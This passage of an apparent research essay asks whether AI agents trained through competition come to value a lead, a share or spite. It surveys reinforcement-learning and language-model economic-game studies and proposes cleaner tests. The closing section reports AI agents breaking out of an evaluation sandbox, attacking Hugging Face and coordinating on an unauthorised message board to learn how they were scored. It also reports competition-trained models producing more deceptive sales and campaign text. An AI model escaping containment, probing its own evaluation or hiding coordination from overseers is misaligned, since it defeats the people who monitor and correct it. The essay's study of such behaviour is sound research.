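which rises whenever *r* does. With a fixed total, an agent's play can't show whether it wants points or a lead, just as it can't show whether it wants an amount or a share. So even ruthless play in such a game doesn't establish a final preference.

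In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), racing drones trained with sparse rewards for competing learned to block their opponents, and one forced another into the frame of a gate. On one track, a drone flew more slowly once its rival had crashed, averaging 5.3 metres per second instead of 5.9 and passing the final gate at 5.4 instead of 8.3. This suggests that it had learned to fly as fast as it needed to win, rather than to maximise its lead.

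After competitive training is over, a better test would let the agent choose whether to give up some of its own reward to lower a rival's. Doing so must bring the agent no later advantage, and the rival must be unable to retaliate or to compete for anything the agent could still get. The agent must understand what its choice does, and the experimenter must record the choice before new rewards retrain the agent.

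Suppose the agent has picked 10 apples, another 10 are still on the trees, and the time for picking is over. The agent can give up one of its apples to press a button that destroys five others. The table shows whether it would press the button, depending on what it values and whose apples the button destroys.

| What the agent values | 5 of a richer rival's 20 apples | All 5 of a poorer rival's apples | 5 apples that nobody picked |
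|---|---|---|---|
| Its own apples | no | no | no |
| Not being behind | yes, if it minds enough | no | no |
| The size of its lead | yes | yes | no |
| Its share of all apples that still exist | yes | yes | yes |

A fourth button that destroys nothing would be a useful check, because an agent that gave up resources to press it would be acting out of habit or would have misunderstood the choice.

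### Fighting over scarce apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a simple video game called Gathering. Each apple was worth 1 point and grew back after a while. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival. Hits earned no points directly, but two hits removed the rival from the game for a time.

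After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. To see why, suppose an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25. If one apple grows every 10 steps, two agents who share them get 1.5 apples each over the 30 steps. An agent that attacks gets none in the first 5 steps but 2.5 in the next 25. If an apple grows at every step and an agent can pick only one every 5 steps, the agent gets 6 apples by picking peacefully and 5 by attacking.

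The designers gave these agents no social preference, and we don't need to assume that they learned one. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards were more aggressive. We would expect this if they attacked to get apples, because an attack takes time now and brings apples later. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents didn't learn to attack.

The same learning method produced cooperation in another game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were nearby when one caught it. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the behaviours, since aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

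Researchers still use Gathering, for example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). An agent that fights in this game may end up with nearly every apple, but it would do so even if it cared only about how many apples it picked.

### Preferences that the designers wrote in

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's two penalties to agents' rewards, one for having less than others and one for having more. The designers chose these preferences, and the agents learned only how to act on them.

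The agents played in groups of five. In a game called Harvest, apples grew back only near other apples, so a group that picked too quickly ruined the orchard. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents rewarded only for their own apples picked too many. Giving just one agent the penalty for being behind was enough to protect the orchard, because that agent fined the others for taking too much. The fines took many points from the group.

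In a second game, Cleanup, apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Envy didn't help, since fining others doesn't clean the water. Groups whose members disliked being ahead did much better, and two of their five members typically did most of the cleaning.

Hughes and colleagues also came close to running the test for spite. They put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button to remove any apples that the richer one hadn't yet collected. Agents rewarded only for their own apples didn't press it. Agents with the envy penalty did, though it gained them no apples. If the rooms held 10 and 20 apples and the envy weight was 5, as in the strongest results from the larger games, the poorer agent would lose 50 points under Fehr and Schmidt's formula for finishing 10 apples behind, five times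 the value of all its own apples.

So a button like this can detect envy. But these agents were still receiving the envy penalty, and Hughes and colleagues don't mention any reward penalty for pressing the button. The agent with the button was also the poorer one, so the experiment can't distinguish a wish to catch up from a wish to be ahead.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) also adds a social motive to the rewards of agents that play Cleanup. By the end of training, the added term was small compared with the reward from apples. It mainly helped the agents discover that cleaning was worthwhile.

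McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different degrees of concern for others. They described how rewards were divided by an angle,

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

At 0 degrees the others get nothing, at 45 degrees they get as much as the agent on average, and at 90 degrees the agent gets nothing. Each agent had a target angle, and its utility was

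*U* = *r* − *w* · |target − *θ*|,

where *w* sets how much the target matters. Doubling everyone's rewards leaves the angle unchanged, so the second term is a share-based preference, although it concerns what the agents have earned rather than everything they could have. The designers again wrote it in. They used only targets between 0 and 90 degrees. McKee and colleagues describe competitive agents, which want to be as far ahead as possible, but did not train any.

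In a version of Harvest, altruistic populations (with a target of 90 degrees) earned an average total of 1,553 points, compared with 588 for selfish populations (with a target of 0). But the altruists' rewards were much less equal, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, while the selfish populations scored 0.90. Most of the altruists worked for the others' benefit, and a few collected the rewards. Those few were altruists too, so unequal rewards alone don't show that the agents who received the most were competing for them.

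The selfish agents could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. At first they did this so often that their total rewards were negative, but they soon learned to stop. Agents trained on relative reward would have learned to keep doing it. In a group of five, each fine lowers the others' average by 12.5 points and the agent's own score by only 1, and by Schaffer's reasoning fining would be worthwhile in any group of up to 50. The comparison isn't perfect, because a target of 0 degrees also gives agents a slight incentive to leave others with nothing, but the selfish agents cared mostly about their own rewards and stopped harming others when it didn't benefit them.

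### Can evolution write in a preference?

Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could give learning agents a dislike of inequality without a designer adding it. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) shows how evolution might produce some kind of social preference. Its simulated animals learn from rewards, and evolution changes how much reward they get from prey and from predators. In two of the runs, prey evolved strongly positive social rewards. Predators usually evolved positive rewards for other predators, which makes sense because following one can lead to prey. In another run, prey that stayed together for protection coexisted with prey that relied on escaping alone.

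Evolution can therefore change what an agent finds rewarding as well as how it behaves, so it can directly produce a final preference that no designer chose. In this case, the preference was for company. Prey surrounded by predators have a good reason to stay together, but a world in which a few agents fought over a fixed supply of food might have a different result.

*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models how strategies evolve in a population that plays the ultimatum game. Spite rises sharply once prejudice passes a critical level, and then persists alongside unfair offers. Under strong selection, spite is less common in larger populations, which fits Schaffer's argument that harming a rival is most advantageous when there are few rivals. However, the model covers only which strategies spread, so it doesn't show what an agent following one of them would want in a different game.

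In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In each round, the model produced many variants, and the method selected a new warrior that did well against all the previous winners.

Warrior programs evolved against a single opponent could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human-designed ones, but each defeated only about 28 percent of them. With more rounds, the warriors did better against opponents they had never met, and warriors from separate runs behaved more alike. Competition can push programs towards similar behaviour from different starting points.

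But destroying opponents is how a warrior wins, and it has no other reward to give up. One common strategy is to fill parts of the memory with instructions that stop any program that runs them. Such a warrior could do the same in a memory with no opponents, because its code does nothing else. So it isn't enough for aggression to continue after the competition ends. The agent must also choose to harm the rival when it could do something better for itself.

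### Language models trained to bargain

Language models are a less clean test because they are first trained on human writing. Piche and colleagues trained several openly available models to maximize their own scores in three two-player games. The models started out fairly cooperative, but their average rewards fell to the level of purely greedy play in every game.

In two of the games, players claimed items from a common pool. If the claims added up to more than the pool, each player received a share proportional to its claim. With ten coins available and a rival who claims all ten, a player who asks for five gets 3.3 coins, and one who asks for ten gets five. A player therefore does best by claiming everything, even if it is indifferent to what the rival gets.

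Claiming everything can leave both players worse off when they value different things. Suppose there are ten hats and ten balls, and one player values each hat at 10 points and each ball at 1, while the other values each hat at 1 and each ball at 10. If each takes only what it values most, both get 100 points. If both claim everything, each gets half of everything, worth 55 points. The rule for dividing the items is enough to explain why both players claim them all, so their claims don't show that only the whole pool would satisfy them.

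With a different training method, which accounts for how each action affects the other player, the models learned to cooperate and to punish greedy opponents. Punishing left the models worse off in the short run but encouraged opponents to treat them better later, so it isn't evidence of a preference for opponents doing badly.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, directly compared training on own reward with training on relative reward. Two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, talked about how to divide some books, hats and balls, and got nothing if their final proposals didn't match. If one player's items were worth *X* points to it and the other's were worth *Y* to the other, the first player's reward was

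*X* + *λY*.

When *λ* was 0, each player was rewarded only for its own points. When *λ* was 1, the players shared a score, and when it was −1, each was rewarded for its lead over the other. A deal worth 4 points to one player and 6 to the other is better for the first player than no deal if *λ* is 0, but worse if *λ* is −1.

The model trained for up to ten rounds, playing about 500 games in each and then learning from the more successful conversations. With *λ* at 0, its average score against a copy of itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and the proportion of games ending in agreement rose from 7 to 96 percent. With *λ* at −1, it got better at reaching agreements with its copies but routinely failed to reach them with people, and it didn't improve against GPT-4.

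The model's failures with people could reflect spite, refusal to accept losing deals (which its training rewarded), or mistakes in matching proposals. One test would be to tell the model trained with *λ* at −1 that only its own points now count, and see whether it still gives some up to lower the other player's score. Such a test for a lasting preference would combine Liao and colleagues' training with Hughes and colleagues' button, which none of the studies here seems to have done. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), the language model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower an opponent's score, but it was reacting to an aggressive move, and the experiment tested an existing model rather than training one by competition.

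Researchers now also use zero-sum self-play to improve language models' general abilities. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that models trained this way develop reasoning skills that transfer broadly. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several such methods in games such as Don't Say It, where each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. If reasoning learned in a contest carries over to other tasks, a habit of treating others as rivals might too. Researchers would have to measure this separately, because a model can get better at reasoning without becoming more spiteful.

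### Competing for customers, voters and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and another language model playing 20 different people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the writing model to produce texts like the version the majority chose. In a second method, which the table shows, the writing model also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version.

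| Model and task | How often it beat its untrained version | What El and Zou measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
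| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After training, one sales model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the prompts included instructions to be truthful. People chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

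The paper's headline percentages can make these changes look larger than they are. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, for example, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Dishonesty also did not always help the models win, as Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often.

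These results are about honesty and harmful content, and only indirectly about market share. The training selected texts that won a larger share of a fixed audience than a competing text did. But the same model wrote both texts, and it never had the chance to give up some of its own customers to take some from a competitor. A model that exaggerates may be trying to sell more, or it may only be producing the kind of text that won before.

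To test whether a model trained by competition has come to value market share, one could let it choose between winning more customers in a large market and winning fewer customers but a larger share of a small one.

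## What language models show in tests and in use

A language model can play an economic game thousands of times in a day, so researchers have given models many of the games that revealed people's concern for fairness and status. The results are harder to interpret than those from people because the models' training data includes descriptions of these games and how people play them, developers have trained the models to give answers that users like, and the money is imaginary.

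### Dividing money with someone who can refuse

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave the ultimatum game to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and five models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The total to be split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. Each model gave the amount it would offer as proposer and the lowest share it would accept as responder. The last two columns of the table come from straight lines that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the responders' answers.

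| Model | Average offer | Average lowest share accepted | Lowest share of $10 | Lowest share of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 33% | 16% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | 47% | 46% | 47% |

These demands look more like a concern for fairness than an effect of steep utility, which can't explain them here any more than it can in people. The models differ greatly in how much of this concern they show. GPT-5 mini plays almost exactly like the selfish player of economic theory. Mistral's demand for 47 percent would require an envy weight of about 7 in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, compared with 4 for the most envious tenth of people.

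DeepSeek and Gemma request a smaller share as the total grows, but more money. DeepSeek's request rises from about $2.40 of $10 to about $380 of $10,000. Andersen and colleagues found the same pattern in Indian villages, where a small part of a year's income was very useful to the responders. The models had no use for the money, so they may have learned from human writing that people don't turn down large sums on principle.

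Llama 3.3 is the only model whose demands clearly rise with the stakes, and they rise only when it plays for itself against another AI. In those games, the lowest share it accepts climbs from 2 percent of $10 to 53 percent of $10,000. In every other pairing, its minimum is about 7 percent or less. The rise does not seem to reflect greater ambition when there is more to win, because the same model offers more than 90 percent of the total when it proposes a split to another AI. An agent that wanted a large share for itself would not offer that much to an opponent that, if it thinks alike, would accept about half.

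The models' explanations suggest a simpler reason for such generosity. In many of them, rejection is the main danger and a large offer is the way to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer the other $9 to an AI. Some explanations also cited tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game is played only once. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful has made them too generous, and calculate that all six models gave up a substantial part of what they could have earned.

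Other studies also find that models are less inclined than people to refuse low offers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, Qwen and Llama accepted lower offers than people did, but DeepSeek did not. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which measures aversion to unequal payoffs, to models' choices. These choices showed less aversion than people's to having less than the other player, but more aversion to having more.

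Such fitted weights depend heavily on the design of the game. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used totals of 2 to 10 units and offers in whole units. With a total of 2, the smallest positive offer is half, so a responder can't show that it would accept less. The study also used models' average offers to estimate how much they dislike being ahead. But in the ultimatum game, a model may make a generous offer only to avoid refusal.

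### Giving when refusal is no threat

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models with a version of the dictator game. The model keeps everything if the other player rejects its offer, so it has no strategic reason to share. Most models offered close to half under at least some wordings, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference to the offers.

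Cook and colleagues concluded that most of these models dislike inequality more than people do. For Mistral Small 3.2, they estimated a weight of about 2.3 on the dislike of having more than the other player, compared with about 0.4 for people. Taken literally, a weight above 1 means the model would throw away its own money just to reduce its lead.

The offers can't really establish weights this precisely. The fitted formula has three unknowns: the weight on being ahead, the weight on being behind and the amount of randomness in the model's choices. Its predictions depend only on how quickly offers become rarer on each side of an equal split, so many combinations fit equally well. For example, weights of 1 and 1 with a randomness of 1 predict the same offers as weights of 0.75 and 0.25 with a randomness of 0.5. The experiment is good evidence that many models favour equal splits, but it can't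 measure how much they would mind being behind.

Some models also seem to have reasoned as if they were playing the ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing. In the game they were playing, a rejection would have left them with the whole pot. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, defended an offer of 40 percent by pointing out that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. Gemma 3 defended its tiny offers on the grounds that the other player would probably accept something rather than nothing.

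Small changes in wording could affect offers more than anything else. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6 percent when it advised "Player A", 29 percent when the prompt addressed it as a participant, and 51 percent when the prompt described the game from outside and told it to act as Player A. Llama 4 Scout went from about 1 percent as an adviser to about 45 percent as a player. A model that splits fairly in a two-player game may not do so when dividing resources in other settings. According to Araujo and Uhlig, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that models rarely minimise inequality when they allocate resources.

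### Paying to make someone else poorer

A model might give up its own money to reduce another's holdings in order to be ahead or to punish unfairness. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents* (2025) had models judge how one player divided $30 with another. Each model could let the division stand and keep $10, or pay part of that $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. DeepSeek-v3 punished unequal divisions most often, and Qwen-2.5 rarely did.

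A judge could punish here out of either fairness or envy, because a player who keeps $25 of the $30 has treated the other player badly and is also $15 richer than the judge. If the judge received $40 instead of $10, it would be richer than either player. Still punishing only the unfair divisions would then show a concern for fairness.

*neuralFOMO* tested more directly whether models favor relative or absolute points. Each of its eight models chose among options that gave points to itself and to another model. One set of options was as follows.

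| Option | Model's points | Other's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

An agent that cares only about its own points chooses A. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an agent that minds being behind but not being ahead chooses B if its envy weight is above 0.5. An agent that values each point of its lead at between 0.2 and 2 of its own points also chooses B. Only an agent that cares even more about its lead chooses C or D. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which rules out pure self-interest in points but could reflect either a dislike of losing or a wish to win by a lot.

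Llama 4 Maverick switched to options that greatly reduced the other model's score, even when this left Maverick with fewer points. This is weaker evidence of a status motive because the instructions described the exercise as a scored evaluation alongside a competitor. A model that interprets those instructions as describing a contest may lower its rival's score to follow them.

*neuralFOMO* sometimes draws conclusions that go well beyond the models' choices. Mistral Small and Claude both consistently chose the same option and gave ethical reasons, but the paper describes Mistral Small's choice as cooperation and Claude's as a possible cover for competition. The study also asked models to rate statements about envy, and Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that a lesser model could surpass it. Such answers show that a model can write in the voice of an envious person, and the paper acknowledges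 that models may invent emotional states.

A more neutral task would help. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a standard one in which the player makes six choices, each among nine ways of giving points to itself and someone else. The player's score is an angle,

arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for itself − 50)].

A player that averages 85 points for itself and 50 for the other scores 0 degrees, which counts as individualist. One that averages 80 for itself and 20 for the other scores −45 degrees, which counts as competitive because it is below about −12 degrees. The choices are not described as a contest, so a model's competitive score would be harder to explain as following instructions. But the angle wouldn't show whether the model wanted to be ahead of the other player or wanted a larger share of their combined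 points.

### Inferring a utility function from choices

Researchers can try to place many outcomes on one scale by having a model make many choices between two outcomes at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between outcomes across many different scenarios and tested whether one utility function could account for the answers. They wanted to find out whether models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions from their training data.

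In a common version of the calculation, the probability that a model chooses *A* over *B* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))),

where *u*_A and *u*_B are the two outcomes' utilities. If a model chooses *A* over *B* 73 percent of the time, *A* is about 1 unit above *B*. If it also chooses *B* over *C* 73 percent of the time, *A* should be 2 units above *C*, and the model should choose *A* over *C* about 88 percent of the time. If it chooses *A* over *C* only half the time, the three answers don't fit on one scale. Mazeika and colleagues report that the choices of more capable models fit together better.

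This method could in principle measure how steeply a model values its share of resources. We would ask the model to choose between a guaranteed 50 percent share and various chances of getting 100 percent, then check that its choices between gambles agree with the rest of the scale. Mazeika and colleagues examined whether models value gambles at their expected utility, but for outcomes in general rather than for shares of a total.

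Coherent answers don't establish that a model will act on them, because a model that has learned what a helpful assistant would say could answer consistently about outcomes it will never face. The answers may also depend on features of the question that shouldn't matter. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models a choice between two identical investments labelled A and B. An unbiased model would choose each half the time, but several, including Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, almost always chose the same one. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

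Buchanan and Foster corrected for the first problem by asking every question in both orders. They found that the models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was not. This makes steepness harder to measure, because it depends on the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

Standard tests also may not predict what a model does when its aims conflict. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 established tests of concern for themselves, for others, for equality and for the environment. The models also played three games in which these concerns conflicted, including one about a shared resource that players can exhaust. The preferences they showed in the tests did not reliably predict how they played.

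The same action can come from different preferences. A model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because it expects something in return or because it has misjudged its opponent. It may also look selfish when it has only failed to think ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with habits such as planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. Their estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. So the models seem to have some stable tendencies, but short questionnaires can miss them.

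### Are models cautious with money?

The clearest measurements of risk attitudes come from Buchanan and Foster's main experiment. A model chose between two investments after reading each one's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. They then fitted the formula

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return and *σ* the standard deviation, both in percent. (This *β* is not a fairness weight.) The formula follows from a utility function *x* − *βx*², where *x* is the return. It is concave if *β* is positive, linear if it is zero and convex if it is negative.

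All twelve models had a positive *β*, so all were risk-averse. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. These estimates imply that, given a choice between a return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 40, Qwen should usually take the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one.

This is evidence against convex utility, but only for ordinary investments. The formula can't describe very large gains, because a function like *x* − *βx*² eventually turns downward. For Ministral, it peaks at a return of 44 percent, so any higher return would count as worse. The prompts also gave returns as percentages without stating the portfolio's size. They referred to "your annual financial portfolio", which invites models to answer like a prudent investor, since human writing on personal finance often advises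 against big risks. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

Risk aversion in one task may not carry over to another. The investment formula accounts for 91 percent of the variation in Gemma-2-9B's choices. But *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the same model gambles with three possible outcomes and found that its preferences matched neither expected utility theory nor the main psychological alternative. In the risk game from *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, some models were less risk-averse than people.

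*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) examines the shape of the curve more carefully. It fits many kinds of utility function, including some that bend downward over one range and upward over another, and interprets a curve's shape only after checking that the curve predicts the model's choices. An AI could be cautious about small sums and still gamble for enormous ones, and a formula that can bend only one way would not show this.

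Developers can also change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1, one to be nearly indifferent to risk and the other to be cautious, and both chose much as intended. This is encouraging for proposals to make AIs risk-averse, although the investments were again ordinary and imaginary. It also means a measured risk attitude may come from a developer's training rather than from human writing.

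None of these experiments offered a model gambles over computing power, which an AI agent could actually use, or over shares of everything attainable.

### Copying people or a preference of its own

Human writing could explain nearly all of these results. The most telling example is in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which induced emotions in models before they played the ultimatum game. Most models, like people, rejected more offers when the induced emotion was sadness or disgust. The paper suggests this is because researchers have written a great deal about the effect, and that writing was probably in the models' training data. It is hard to see why else sadness would make a model reject more offers.

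Researchers could separate imitation from other sources by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the same model after it has been trained to act as an assistant. The demands probably come from human writing if the base model already makes them, and more likely from the further training if they appear only afterward. Araujo and Uhlig attribute their models' generosity to assistant training, but they didn't test the models without it.

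The closest results to this comparison come from Cook and colleagues' tests of three versions of Phi 4, two of which had extra training in reasoning. When the prompt addressed the models as participants, the original offered about 54 percent of the pot and the reasoning versions offered about 36 and 34 percent. When the prompt told them to act as Player A, all three offered around 45 percent. Training in mathematics and logic may therefore have made the models less generous without anyone rewarding them for keeping money, but the effect depended on the prompt's wording.

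Researchers have more often varied the role that a model plays. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offers about 92 percent of $10 to another AI when it plays for itself and about 20 percent when it advises a person. So the model treats its own money differently from a user's. But this doesn't show that it has a preference of its own, because people have also written a great deal about AIs. A model in the role of an AI could be copying a selfless robot servant from one story or a power-hungry computer from another. Ma found, in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, that models given human identities did not always behave like people in dictator games.

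Unfamiliar situations make it harder for a model to repeat what it has read. Cook and colleagues disguised their dictator game as a currency trade with the same payoffs. Offers fell towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models' written reasoning suggests that offers fell partly because the models didn't recognise the game. Their earlier fairness may have depended on knowing what people usually do in the dictator game.

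The disguise changed more than the game's name, though. A trader owes a bank no share of the profits, so someone who sincerely cares about fairness might also keep everything. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would keep two parties with equal claims and change only what they divide. For example, two AIs could split time on a shared machine or units of a resource that the experimenter made up.

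These tests also leave out the most direct test of a share-based preference, which is to vary the total while keeping the model's own amount fixed. Araujo and Uhlig varied the total, but their responders named a percentage, and the proposer got whatever the responder didn't. A better test would have a model choose between 20 units of storage from a pool of 100 and 22 units from a pool of 1,000, and nobody would get the rest of either pool.

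If a model consistently took the 20 units, as an agent with a share-based preference would, imitation of people would be a weak explanation, since people seldom object to resources that nobody owns. But the model might have treated the numbers as exam marks, where 20 out of 100 is much better than 22 out of 1,000. The experimenter would need to change the order of the options, describe the pools without fractions, and check whether the model made the same choice when it could use the storage for a real task.

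### What agents have done outside such tests

AI agents that work for hours or days with real tools can benefit from real resources, so their behaviour could reveal more than answers about imaginary money. The best-documented case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation, without being asked to, broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

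METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and an outside researcher to OpenAI for six days to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. On this account, they sought access to other computers as a means to that end. An agent with this goal has a reason to take any access that helps it find out, but no reason to take more once it knows.

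The agents also coordinated through an unauthorised message board. This fits a common aim better than rivalry, because agents that each wanted a large share of everything for themselves would have had reason to be wary of one another. The evidence is weak, however, since rivals also cooperate while they benefit from it, and the agents had no obvious occasion to divide anything.

Even a careful reading of the agents' messages can't establish where their motives came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

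Experiments in which models compete for customers, such as El and Zou's, also leave the motive unclear, but collusion can be more informative. Araujo and Uhlig cite Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who show that language models can collude. Suppose that two sellers who keep prices high each have half the market and earn $50, and that either could cut its price, take 90 percent of the market and earn $30. A seller that wants money would keep its price high, while one that values market share would cut it. Collusion of this kind would therefore count against a strong desire for market share, if the sellers knew they could take more of the market. Price cutting would be harder to interpret, because a seller may cut prices to drive a rival out and earn more later.

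More fundamentally, records of agents taking resources are weak evidence of how steeply the agents' utility rises with resources. An agent that can take another machine without risk or effort will do so if the machine is even slightly useful, whatever the shape of its utility function. An agent with a thousand machines may be using most of them only to recheck its work, like Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips.

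An agent's risky choices reveal more about its utility function, but only if we know what it believed about its chance of success. Suppose an agent has 10 machines and can try to seize 10 more, losing everything if it fails. If its utility is the square root of the number of machines, it tries when it thinks its chance of success is above 71 percent. The threshold is 50 percent if its utility is linear, and 25 percent if its utility is the square of the number. If the agent thinks its chance is 90 percent, it tries in all three cases. If it thinks its chance is 20 percent, it doesn't try in any of them, so even the agent with convex utility looks content with what it has.

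The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. An agent that has misread its instructions might think it is allowed to use the machines, so it sees no risk in taking them. Another may think it is in a simulation, where losing everything would do it no harm. Either could look like a reckless gambler in the log.

Logs usually don't show whether an agent wants a larger amount of resources or a larger share of them, because the total seldom changes while the agent is choosing how much to take. An agent that fills a data centre may want as many machines as possible, all the machines in the building or only enough to finish its job. Developers who still have the agent could restart it in a sealed copy of its surroundings and change the number of machines, the chance of getting caught or whether a rival is using the rest. They could then offer it a guaranteed part of the hardware and see how large that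 part has to be before it stops trying to take everything.
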